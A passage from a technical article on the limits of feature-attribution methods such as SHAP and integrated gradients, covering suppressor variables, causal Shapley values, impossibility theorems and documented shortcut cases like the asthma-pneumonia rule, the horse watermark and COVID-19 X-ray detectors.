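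A dishonest developer can also manipulate a model's outputs for impossible combinations of features, so a neutral-looking plot does not prove that the model is neutral. Huang and Hooker describe how a developer can flatten an insurance model's plot for age by changing its outputs only for combinations such as a young driver with decades of experience, which leaves predictions for real customers almost unchanged.

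Conditional scores avoid impossible inputs. However, they require estimates of how every group of features depends on every other, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that these are hard to obtain. The paper describes the choice between the two kinds of score as an ongoing debate.

Even weak correlations between features can disturb an attribution ranking. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino simulated data with 50 features whose typical correlation was about 0.2. They compared the rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other methods with the true coefficients behind the data. With independent features, the agreement was nearly perfect. With correlated features, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some of the 500 runs gave a negative correlation.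 Because the rankings were compared with the true coefficients and not with what each model had learned, some of the disagreement may come from the models themselves, since a model can predict well while spreading weight over correlated features in the wrong proportions.

A low score is no safer to interpret than a high one. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) simulated data from a known causal diagram and found that random forests and neural networks could give low importance to variables that correlated strongly with the outcome. For example, if one feature affects the outcome only through another, a model that has the second feature gains nothing from the first. A surrogate can likewise go unnoticed while the dataset contains a better stand-in for the same hidden cause, then receive the highest score when someone removes the better one.

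### Suppressors

An interventional score shows that the model relies on a feature. A model can rely on a suppressor, which carries no information about the label on its own, so the score doesn't prove that the feature carries such information, though many people take it to.

In the earlier example, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$. Let the signal $s$ be the label itself, $+1$ for sick patients and $-1$ for healthy ones, in equal numbers, and let the noise $d$ be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Classifying by $x_1$ alone is right 84% of the time, while using $x_2$ alone is no better than guessing, at 50%. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ is always right, so any good training program will find it.

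Now consider a sick patient whose noise happens to be $-1$. The features are $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -1$, and the model correctly outputs 1. Because the model is linear, the interventional score is each weight times the feature's distance from its mean:

$$\phi_1 = 1 \times (0 - 0) = 0$$

$$\phi_2 = -1 \times (-1 - 0) = 1$$

The feature $x_2$ gets all the credit, even though it has nothing to do with the disease. Conditional scores give each feature one half. Both results are calculated correctly. A reading of $x_1 = 0$ is equally likely for sick and healthy patients, so the prediction also requires $x_2$, which shows that noise has lowered the reading.

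In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how a range of methods behave in a slightly more general version of this problem, where the noise in the two features has correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$.

| Method | What it measures | Non-zero score for the suppressor? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | Change in output for a small change in the feature | Yes |
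| Integrated gradients | Accumulated change from a baseline | Yes |
| SHAP, interventional or conditional | Average change when the feature becomes known | Yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to the input that reverses the decision | Yes |
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy when the feature's values are shuffled | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output with the feature set to each value in turn | Yes |
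| Pattern | Covariance between the feature and the model's output | No |
| M-plot | Average output among cases that have a given value | No |
| FIRM | Variability of the curve in the M-plot | No |

The last three methods pass because they measure association between the feature and the output. In the example the output is $s$, which is unrelated to $d$, so they detect none. A Shapley value based on explained variance also passes, but Martin and Haufe point out that this holds only for that example and one way of approximating the calculation.

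Keeping only the highest scores doesn't solve the problem. In the setting Wilming and colleagues analysed, the suppressor's weight is $|c|\,s_1/s_2$ times the informative feature's weight. This ratio can exceed two if the noise varies much more in the informative feature than in the suppressor.

Haufe and colleagues turn the test into a requirement, the statistical association property, which says that a feature should receive a non-zero score only if it is associated with the label. They add layer-wise relevance propagation to the list of methods that fail. They also explain why a popular check on explanations, deleting a high-scoring feature to see whether accuracy falls, misses the problem. Deleting a suppressor also lowers accuracy, from 100% to 84% in the example above.

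The consequences can be serious when the suppressor is a sensitive attribute. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a disease marker whose normal level depends on sex, just as normal blood pressure depends on age. Sex then receives a nonzero score even if the disease is equally common in men and women. An auditor could mistake this for discrimination, when the model is using sex to correct for a difference in the marker that is unrelated to the disease.

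One can reply that the score is correct, because the model does use $x_2$ and editing that entry will change the output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* defends interventional scores for this reason. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods are meant to find the features a model uses, but they object that people who read the scores usually want to know something else.

The reply is strong if the concern is distribution shift. Suppose a new instrument breaks the link, so that the noise in $x_1$ is independent of $x_2$. Subtracting $x_2$ then adds noise instead of removing it, and accuracy falls from 100% to 76%, which is worse than the 84% from $x_1$ alone. The high score for $x_2$ correctly indicated this dependence. But the score can't show whether the feature is a shortcut or a suppressor, and the two need different remedies, because removing a suppressor reduces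 accuracy for as long as the link holds.

Methods that meet the requirement of Haufe and colleagues have a different limitation. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* extends the Pattern method to non-linear models. The extended method fits a linear model around one prediction, as LIME does, and measures how each feature varies with that linear model's output among nearby training examples. In a test with three features, one of them a suppressor, this brought the suppressor's score almost to zero, while LIME and SHAP gave it substantial importance.

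But a feature can be relevant even if it has no association with the label on its own. Suppose the label is 1 when two fair coin tosses differ and 0 when they match. The two tosses together determine the label, although neither is associated with it alone. A method that strictly followed the requirement would have to give both tosses a score of zero.

### Adding a causal diagram

Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley, short for causal context Shapley, to keep such combinations while giving suppressors no credit. Their main example is a blood test for diabetes taken by patients who ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Blood glucose $G$ depends on carbohydrate intake $C$, on whether the patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$) and on random noise $U$:

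$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

Diabetes affects 15% of the patients and is unrelated to what they eat for breakfast. Yet for a patient with a glucose reading of 130, the correct probability of diabetes is 99% if the carbohydrate intake at breakfast was 20, 21% if it was 60 and less than 0.1% if it was 100. A large breakfast can explain the high reading without diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates lowering the risk of diabetes, and a careless reader might recommend eating more of them.

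The false association appears because glucose is a collider, a variable with arrows coming in from both carbohydrates and diabetes. Two independent causes become associated among cases that share the same value of their common effect. The new method avoids this by replacing observation of the other features with an intervention on them:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

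cc-Shapley then averages these differences over all groups $S$ with the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets the glucose reading by hand, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, and carbohydrates score zero. Carbohydrate intake still helps interpret a natural glucose reading, but cc-Shapley credits that contribution to glucose. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature with no open path to the label in the causal diagram scores zero. In a second simulation, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed the sign.

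The method needs a causal diagram of the features and the label. It also assumes that the diagram leaves out no common causes, an assumption that fails when a surrogate stands in for an unrecorded hazard. At the chemical plants, the valve is the only feature, so there is nothing to intervene on. The formula reduces to the accident rate with the valve open minus the average rate, which is again +14.3 points. The method corrects the error due to colliders, but even with a complete diagram, its score can still include association from a common cause because it only observes the feature it is scoring.

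The scores also describe how features relate to the label in the world, rather than how a particular model uses them. Computing them requires fitting two models for every pairing of a feature with a group of other features, which soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Martin and Haufe's largest real example had eight proteins and a published causal diagram.

### Impossibility theorems

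*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods, attributions are not guaranteed to show even how a model responds to a feature near a given case, for instance whether a slight change in a watermark's pixels would alter a diagnosis. The family consists of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness, another name for local accuracy, means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average over a baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

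The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature varies continuously around the case in question, and the baseline includes values outside the small range of interest. A single training example outside the range is enough.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

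Now let an analyst use the score, in any way at all, to decide whether the model responds to the feature. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity is the chance of reporting none when there is none, each for the worst model in the class. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already reaches the bound, so an attribution score is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same is true when the score is used to decide whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

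For example, if a model has a single feature, completeness fixes the score as the output at the case minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose the baseline is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the case is at 0. The model $f(x) = x$ outputs 0 at the case and 0 on average, so the score is zero, even though any change in the feature changes the output. Another model outputs 0 within 0.2 of the case and drops steeply to −1 beyond that. Its average output is about −0.8, so the score is about +0.8, even though small changes to the feature don't affect the output. In both models, behaviour far from the case determines the score. The general proof uses this by fixing any behaviour near the case and then adjusting the model elsewhere until the score takes any desired value.

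This result covers the worst case, and training might never produce such awkward models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the tests. Gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of the gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests were about single pixels, but a hospital's mark covers many pixels and is either present or absent, so we can't conclude much from them about whether a heatmap can highlight the mark as a whole.

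Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the models that agree with a known prediction and keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models, as a set, are less able to fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about trees of unlimited depth. An explanation can also become informative if the developer vouches that it holds throughout a neighbourhood of the case. Much of what people learn from an attribution therefore depends on already knowing that the model is simple.

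The theorems don't rule out every way of measuring how a model responds to a feature. In a linear model, dividing an interventional score by the feature's distance from its mean gives the feature's exact weight, unless that distance is zero. For very small changes to a feature, the gradient is reliable by definition. For larger changes, an analyst can query the model directly instead, by changing the feature many times and recording the output. This works for any model whose output can't change faster than a known rate. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 queries would detect whether a 5% change in the pixels changes the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

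Many surrogates in tabular data are much easier to check because they have only two values, such as "valve opened" or "drug given", so the theorem's assumption of continuous variation doesn't hold. For any one case, reversing the entry and querying the model once more shows whether its prediction depends on that entry.

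## Treatments and operator actions found in clinical and engineering records

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known surrogate in tabular data is a history of asthma, which lowered the predicted risk of death in several models of pneumonia patients. An American research project found it in the mid-1990s while comparing ways to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes.

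The project also tried a program that learned simple if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read the rules, and one rule predicted a lower risk of dying for patients with a history of asthma. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the project's doctors about this rule. They considered asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, yet they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek care sooner. Hospitals probably admitted most of them at once, possibly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

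Used as planned, a model with this pattern could have endangered asthma patients by recommending that they be sent home, without the care that made them low-risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but it has a single weight for asthma, which anyone can read and change. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing and worried more about patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnancy, which might also bring aggressive treatment and so look protective. Reversing the asthma entry and rerunning the network would have shown whether it had learned the asthma pattern, but would not have revealed patterns in features that nobody suspected.

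Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the project's datasets. It covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died, and described each with 46 features from the medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray. The model had a shape function for each feature and ten terms for pairs of features. On 4,352 patients held out for testing, its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843), so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy.

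The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients in the latter two groups, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care. The team had missed these two patterns in the 1990s.

The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, contained another surrogate. Most patients had a value of zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. Risk was lower at zero, probably because doctors seldom order the test for patients who look healthy. The curve therefore reflected both measured blood urea nitrogen and doctors' impressions of their patients' health.

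The doctors' explanation for asthma is plausible, but these data can't confirm it because none of the 46 features records treatment or admission to intensive care. Caruana recalls the doctors saying that hospitals "probably" admitted asthma patients immediately, while the 2015 paper states as fact that these patients usually went straight to intensive care. Lengerich and colleagues found a 20% reduction in the odds of death, but this is not an independent replication because their pneumonia records come from the same earlier study and have the same 46 features.

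Asthma could also look protective because the records cover only people whom a hospital admitted. If doctors admitted asthma patients with pneumonia so mild that they would have sent other patients home, the asthma patients in the records would be less ill on average. Asthma would then look protective even if the extra care did nothing. The models adjust for vital signs and laboratory results, which would remove some of this effect but perhaps not all. The model would be unsafe for deciding whom to admit under either explanation, but asthma is a surrogate for care only if the doctors were right that the extra care helped.

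The second dataset that Caruana and colleagues analysed did record treatments. They trained a model on 195,901 hospital patients, with 3,956 features each, to predict who would return within 30 days of discharge. For one patient, the predicted probability was 93%. The six largest contributions all came from drugs given during the last stay, including chemotherapy, steroids and a drug for nausea. Together they added 1.54 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by more than four. Caruana and colleagues inferred that the patient had a cancer that was not responding to treatment, which makes the doses a surrogate for the state of the disease. Someone who read the contributions causally might instead want to withhold the drugs. Chemotherapy can also send people back to hospital through its side effects, and the scores don't separate this effect from that of the disease.

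### Jumps and dips at treatment thresholds

The asthma rule attracted attention because it contradicted what doctors believed. An analyst can look for jumps and reversals in a curve without knowing in advance which features are suspicious. In the preprint *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2022) described both. They called the reversals paradoxes because treatment brings the risk of very ill patients below that of healthier, untreated patients. The version they published in 2025 adds statistical tests.

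An invented example shows how treatment can produce jumps and reversals in recorded risk. Suppose that untreated patients have a 5% risk of death for every mg/dL of creatinine in their blood, and that treatment holds the risk at 10% whatever the level. Everyone above 2 mg/dL would then benefit from treatment. If doctors treat only patients above 4, the recorded risk climbs to 20% just below that level and drops to 10% just above it. If they instead follow the threshold loosely, so that the share of patients treated rises steadily from none at 3 to all at 5, the recorded risk rises from 15% at 3 to about 16% at 3.5, then falls to 15% at 4 and 10% at 5. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight such cases, combining four forms of treatment benefit with strict or loose adherence to a threshold. Every resulting artefact was either a jump or a reversal of direction.

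Their test for a jump compares two versions of a shape function:

$$T_d = \log P(Y \mid X, f) - \log P(Y \mid X, \tilde f)$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the recorded features and outcomes, $f$ is the fitted curve, and $\tilde f$ is the same curve with a straight line in place of the jump. A positive value means the jump fits the outcomes better than the line does. The test for reversals checks whether the curve rises or falls at each step to find where it changes direction. It counts only peaks, because a valley usually marks a healthy range, such as creatinine near 1 mg/dL. Lengerich and colleagues refitted the curve on 100 random resamples of the data to get confidence intervals, which make it less likely that a quirk of a few patients is mistaken for a real jump.

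They applied the method to the pneumonia records and to three releases of MIMIC, a database of intensive care at one Boston hospital. The releases contributed 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays and together span about three decades. With the latest release, MIMIC-IV, they could also check whether treatment changed at the same points as the curve.

| Feature | Pattern in the risk of death | Change across releases | Matching treatment in MIMIC-IV |
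|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | Highest at 3–5 mg/dL, then falls | Stronger in the latest | Dialysis increases sharply at 3 and 6 mg/dL |
| Sodium | Falls above 150 mEq/L | Present in all three | More water and electrolytes given |
| Blood urea nitrogen | Steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then flat | Much weaker | None reported |
| Age | Steps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Only the step at 80 persists | None reported |

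Lengerich and colleagues' main example is creatinine. APACHE II and SOFA, two standard scores for the severity of illness in intensive care, both have a threshold at 3.5 mg/dL, and the APACHE II score never falls as creatinine rises. But in MIMIC-IV, the risk of death peaked at about 3.5 mg/dL and then declined. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, rose sharply on either side of the peak. They suggest that this therapy protects the patients with the highest levels, and that more patients with moderate levels might benefit from it.

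This is better evidence than the pneumonia data can provide, because the treatment is recorded and changes at about the same creatinine levels as the risk. It still doesn't prove that dialysis caused the dip. Many people with very high creatinine have had kidney failure for years and live on regular dialysis, whereas a moderately raised level in intensive care often means the kidneys have just begun to fail along with other organs. These groups could differ in risk even with identical care. Lengerich and colleagues call for prospective studies, which would follow new patients, to establish cause.

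A model can learn such a pattern whatever its cause. For sodium, the risk of death was lower above 155 mEq/L than at 145, the top of the healthy range, so an accurate model trained on these records would rate a severe excess as safer than a slight one. Other patterns faded over time. A model that had learned the steep rise for blood urea nitrogen from the oldest release would have overestimated its importance in the newest, because practice at the same hospital had changed.

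In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) attributes jumps at round numbers "almost always" to human, social or policy effects, but it is harder to find out which effect caused a particular jump. In the pneumonia model, risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86, which are not round numbers. Caruana and colleagues offered retirement and changes in health insurance as a possible reason for the first jump. For the second, they suggested that doctors may treat people over 85 differently, or that the model had too few patients of that age to be reliable. An analyst can use a jump to form a specific question about hospital practice, but needs other evidence to answer it.

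### The timing of laboratory tests

Ordering a laboratory test is also an action. Agniel and colleagues found, without using attribution plots, that the timing of an order often predicts survival better than the test's result. They fitted separate small models for each kind of test, using one randomly chosen result per patient for each test, almost 8.9 million results in all. One model used the patient's age, sex and race along with the result. A second replaced the result with the hour and day of the order and whether the patient had had the test before. For patients with two successive tests of the same kind, it also used the time between them.

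The interval between consecutive tests was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests that could be analysed in pairs, while the result was the best for 56 and the hour of day for 47. Doctors rarely repeat a white blood cell count within a day unless they are worried. Of patients who had a normal count less than a day after an earlier one, 78.9% were alive three years later, compared with more than 95% of those who had an abnormal count at least a year after the last one.

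Timing and results were not interchangeable. For 127 of the 210 tests, a model with both was better than a model with either alone.

Whether a test is associated with higher or lower odds of death depends on why doctors order it. Patients who had a white blood cell count had 45% higher odds of dying than patients of the same age, sex and race who did not have one. Most tests were also associated with higher odds of death, but 22 were associated with lower odds, including cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. Having had a cholesterol test could therefore look protective in an attribution plot, and an analyst might credit the screening when the real reason is that healthy people go to check-ups.

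*Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) supports the link between testing and illness with a separate measure of how ill patients were. It studied 10,000 people who had received anaesthesia and whose general health had been graded on a standard scale. Severely ill patients (class 4) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1), and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. The number of entries in a record can therefore, by itself, be a surrogate for illness.

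The comparison by Agniel and colleagues measures how much information the timing carries, not how much any particular model relies on it. Their models adjusted only for age, sex and race. A model given diagnoses and vital signs would already have much of the information in the timing, so timing might rank lower in its attributions.

### Heating power in a fusion experiment

Engineering records often include control settings alongside measurements, so operator actions easily end up among a model's features. In *Interpreting AI for fusion*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 6,050 runs of DIII-D, a tokamak (a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields). The model predicts tearing modes, instabilities that disrupt the magnetic field and degrade the plasma's performance. Of the training runs, 1,476 had a tearing mode.

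The model had 42 inputs. Of these, 28 summarized profiles, which describe how temperature, density, rotation and other quantities vary from the plasma's core to its edge. The other 14 were single numbers, or scalars, including the power of two heating systems that the operators control.

Farre-Kaga and colleagues excluded magnetic fluctuation signals from their model's inputs to prevent an obvious shortcut. Their software had labelled a run as unstable when these fluctuations stayed above a certain strength, so a model given those signals could have relied on them too heavily.

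The full model had an AUC of 0.85, and a second model trained on the profiles alone reached 0.82. Most of the Shapley analysis used the second model because heating, pressure and some measures of the plasma's shape had consistently large Shapley values in the full model, which made it difficult to see what the profiles contributed. The single number for pressure also overlapped with the pressure profile, so the division of credit between them was ambiguous.

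Control settings ranked high in a model of a real machine, but this doesn't show that they were shortcuts. Heating changes the plasma's temperature and rotation, which affect its stability. In two later test runs, extra heating power kept the plasma stable. The large scores may reflect this physical effect, but they may also reflect the operators' plans, if operators tended to use more power in ambitious experiments that were unstable for other reasons. Separating these explanations would require runs that differed only in heating, and the study had a different aim.

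The drop from 0.85 to 0.82 doesn't isolate the scalars' contribution, because the second model also had more detailed profiles and a different network. The remaining scores may still reflect the heating settings, because the profiles can act as proxies for settings the model no longer receives. Core electron temperature ranked as the most important feature of the second model. This agrees with plasma theory, as Farre-Kaga and colleagues point out, but part of its score could still come from the operators' choice of heating.

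The full model also ran live during 11 new experiments, and its predictions were right in 82% of them. In three of these, the control system redirected some of the heating as the predicted risk rose, and no tearing mode appeared under conditions that had produced one earlier. A model that relied only on the operators' habits could have failed, since the heating now depended on the model's predictions. But the result is weak evidence about the scores for heating power, because there were so few runs and the control system changed only the aim of the heating.

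### Valves in a simulated chemical plant

The closest published match to the relief-valve example comes from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers have used as a benchmark since 1993. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that uses 41 measurements and 12 control settings from this plant to identify which of several known faults has occurred. An automatic controller, not a human operator, adjusts the valves.

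In one fault, the temperature of the cooling water entering the reactor's heat exchanger fluctuates. The data don't include this temperature, only that of the water coming out. The controller responds by adjusting the cooling valve. The network recognized the fault with 99% accuracy, and these were the largest attributions, after normalization:

| Feature | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
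| Reactor temperature | 5.74 | 4.34 |
| Cooling-water valve | 4.00 | 5.01 |
| Cooling-water temperature at the outlet | 0.65 | 2.11 |
| Highest of the other 50 features | 0.39 | 0.23 |

The valve's movement, an action taken against an unrecorded disturbance, ranked first or second among the 53 features. It is reasonable for the network to rely on it, because the network's task is to recognize the disturbance and the movement is a symptom of it. This avoids the conflict in the relief-valve example, where the label was an accident that the action helped to prevent, so the score had the opposite sign from the action's effect.

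The plot could still mislead an engineer deciding what to repair. Gravanis and colleagues found that the same three features were prominent for faults affecting the reactor in general, including a sticking cooling valve. A high score for the valve could therefore mean either that the valve is broken or that it is healthy and compensating for warm water. Retuning the controller would also change how the valve responds to a disturbance, which could make the network less accurate.

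The attribution method can also determine whether an action ranks near the top. When the composition of one of the plant's feeds varied, integrated gradients ranked the cooling valve among the two most important features. SHAP instead gave the highest ranks to the compressor's work and the temperature of the cooling water leaving another part of the plant. Gravanis and colleagues considered SHAP more informative because its top features had deviated further from normal operation. A larger deviation suggests that these features are good symptoms of the disturbance, but doesn't show that they caused it.

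*Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) adds a causal analysis to SHAP on the same simulated plant, because operators need to know both that something is wrong and what to correct.

*Identifying drivers and mitigators for congestion and redispatch* (2023) uses a model to predict how much operators of the German power grid intervene each hour to relieve overloaded lines, and wind power is the main driver. The intervention is the label rather than a feature, so it can't be a surrogate. There seems to be no published case in which a human operator's precaution ranked high in a SHAP plot for a model of industrial accidents, transport failures, blackouts or natural hazards. Such cases may be rare, companies may keep them private, or analysts may have failed to recognize them.

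### What published cases leave unknown

The well-known medical cases show that people can find surrogates by reading a model. They are weaker evidence for SHAP plots, because analysts could read these models directly. The asthma pattern came from a list of rules and later from an additive model, and the creatinine pattern came from an additive model. The two engineering studies used Shapley values on neural networks, but neither established that a high-ranking action was a shortcut.

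Case reports also can't show how often inspection fails, because surrogates that go unnoticed go unreported. The pneumonia project is a rare case in which some misses were found later. In the 1990s, its rule learner exposed asthma as a suspiciously protective condition. Caruana and colleagues later added chest pain and chronic lung disease, and Caruana's talks add heart disease and an obstructed airway. The original inspection thus caught one of at least five such patterns, even though the team had studied the records closely. Five patterns in one dataset are too few to estimate a general rate, and nobody has confirmed that extra care explains all of them.

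The patterns that people did notice all made a dangerous condition look safe, which made them unusually easy to notice. Chemotherapy doses raise the predicted risk of readmission, as most people would expect, so readers could mistake them for an ordinary risk factor, much as they could mistake advertising for a cause of renewals in the SHAP tutorial. Measuring how often readers miss such surrogates requires data in which the shortcut features are already known.

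## Markers and artefacts found in image models

A single pixel has no meaning that an expert could check, so experts can't inspect an image model the way doctors inspected the rule about asthma. Attribution maps have therefore done more to expose shortcuts in image models than in models of tabular data. But a map shows only which parts of an image the model relied on. In the convincing cases, researchers also edited the images or changed the training data, then measured how the model's output changed.

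### The horse watermark

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare such models. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) One model was a neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then adjusted to PASCAL. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of small patches in eight areas of the picture and feeds them to a linear model. The two were about equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a model ranks horse pictures above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

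Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the network responded to the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier often responded to a copyright watermark in the lower left corner. The models' scores had not revealed this difference. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a watermark, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they erased the watermark from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output barely changed. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the classifier mistook for a horse only after they pasted the watermark into the corner. The two versions of each picture differ only in the watermark, so the classifier relied on it in these cases, whether or not the heatmaps are reliable. Edits to single pictures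 can't show how often the watermark decided the outcome across the whole collection. The next section discusses a 2026 challenge to this account.

Many of the remaining horse pictures came from riding tournaments, and in these the classifier relied on the hurdles. It recognized boats by the water at the bottom of the picture, so dry land around a shipwreck, or a sail that covered the water, counted as evidence against a boat. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the network did better because the older design analyses fixed areas of the picture separately, which makes a mark that is always in the same corner easy to use, and because the network had already learned from ImageNet what horses look like.

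### COVID-19 detectors trained on mixed sources

In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources also separated the two classes. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network on data assembled in this way. Their positive images came from a repository of 408 X-rays collected from websites and the figures of scientific papers, and their negative images came from a set of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital.

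The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. A network trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first network's dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations, but simpler models had the same problem, and so did the original network when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

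To find out what the networks were using, they drew attribution maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted laterality markers (letters or tokens that identify the patient's left or right side), arrows printed on the published figures, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart.

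DeGrave and colleagues also trained a pair of generative networks to alter X-rays. One made negative images resemble positive ones, and the other did the reverse. Training penalized the pair if passing an image through both failed to restore the original, which discouraged needless changes. The altered images had more or less cloudy lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also different markers and borders. These changes show how the two sources differ, whether or not a classifier uses the differences. The classifiers' predictions reliably switched to the other class on the altered images, which shows that the classifiers respond to the changes as a whole but doesn't identify which individual changes matter.

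DeGrave and colleagues edited images by hand to test one change at a time. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image, and moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images. For comparison, they made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size.

| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a larger effect |
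|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved up in a negative image | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

The first edit divides the predicted odds by about 280, and the second multiplies them by about a million. The comparison with random patches is needed because pasting anything into an X-ray could change a network's prediction. Each row describes a single image, so these numbers are not averages.

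DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as the original ones. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both places, a model can use it as a shortcut and still perform well at an outside hospital. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of disease. The drop in performance at outside hospitals directly supports part of this estimate, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts that also work there.

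A heatmap can't localize some shortcuts because they affect the whole image, as when images from one source are slightly sharper. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to search for such shortcuts without attribution. It applies networks that each detect one image property, such as sharpness or contrast, to a dataset. If a detector separates the positive from the negative images better than chance, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. These results don't show whether a particular model trained on COVIDx uses either property.

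A model can learn the features that make a shortcut possible before it is trained on any labels. Many image models first learn from unlabelled pictures, and developers then build classifiers on top of them. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, applied attribution methods to such models and to anomaly detectors, which flag unusual pictures. They found that the models relied on irrelevant content in medical and industrial images and performed worse when the data changed.

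### Hospital marks in pneumonia X-rays

Earlier work on pneumonia models had shown how a hospital can be a common cause of a mark and a diagnosis. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

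A network trained on both of these hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital does not help, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. On images from Indiana, it was 0.815.

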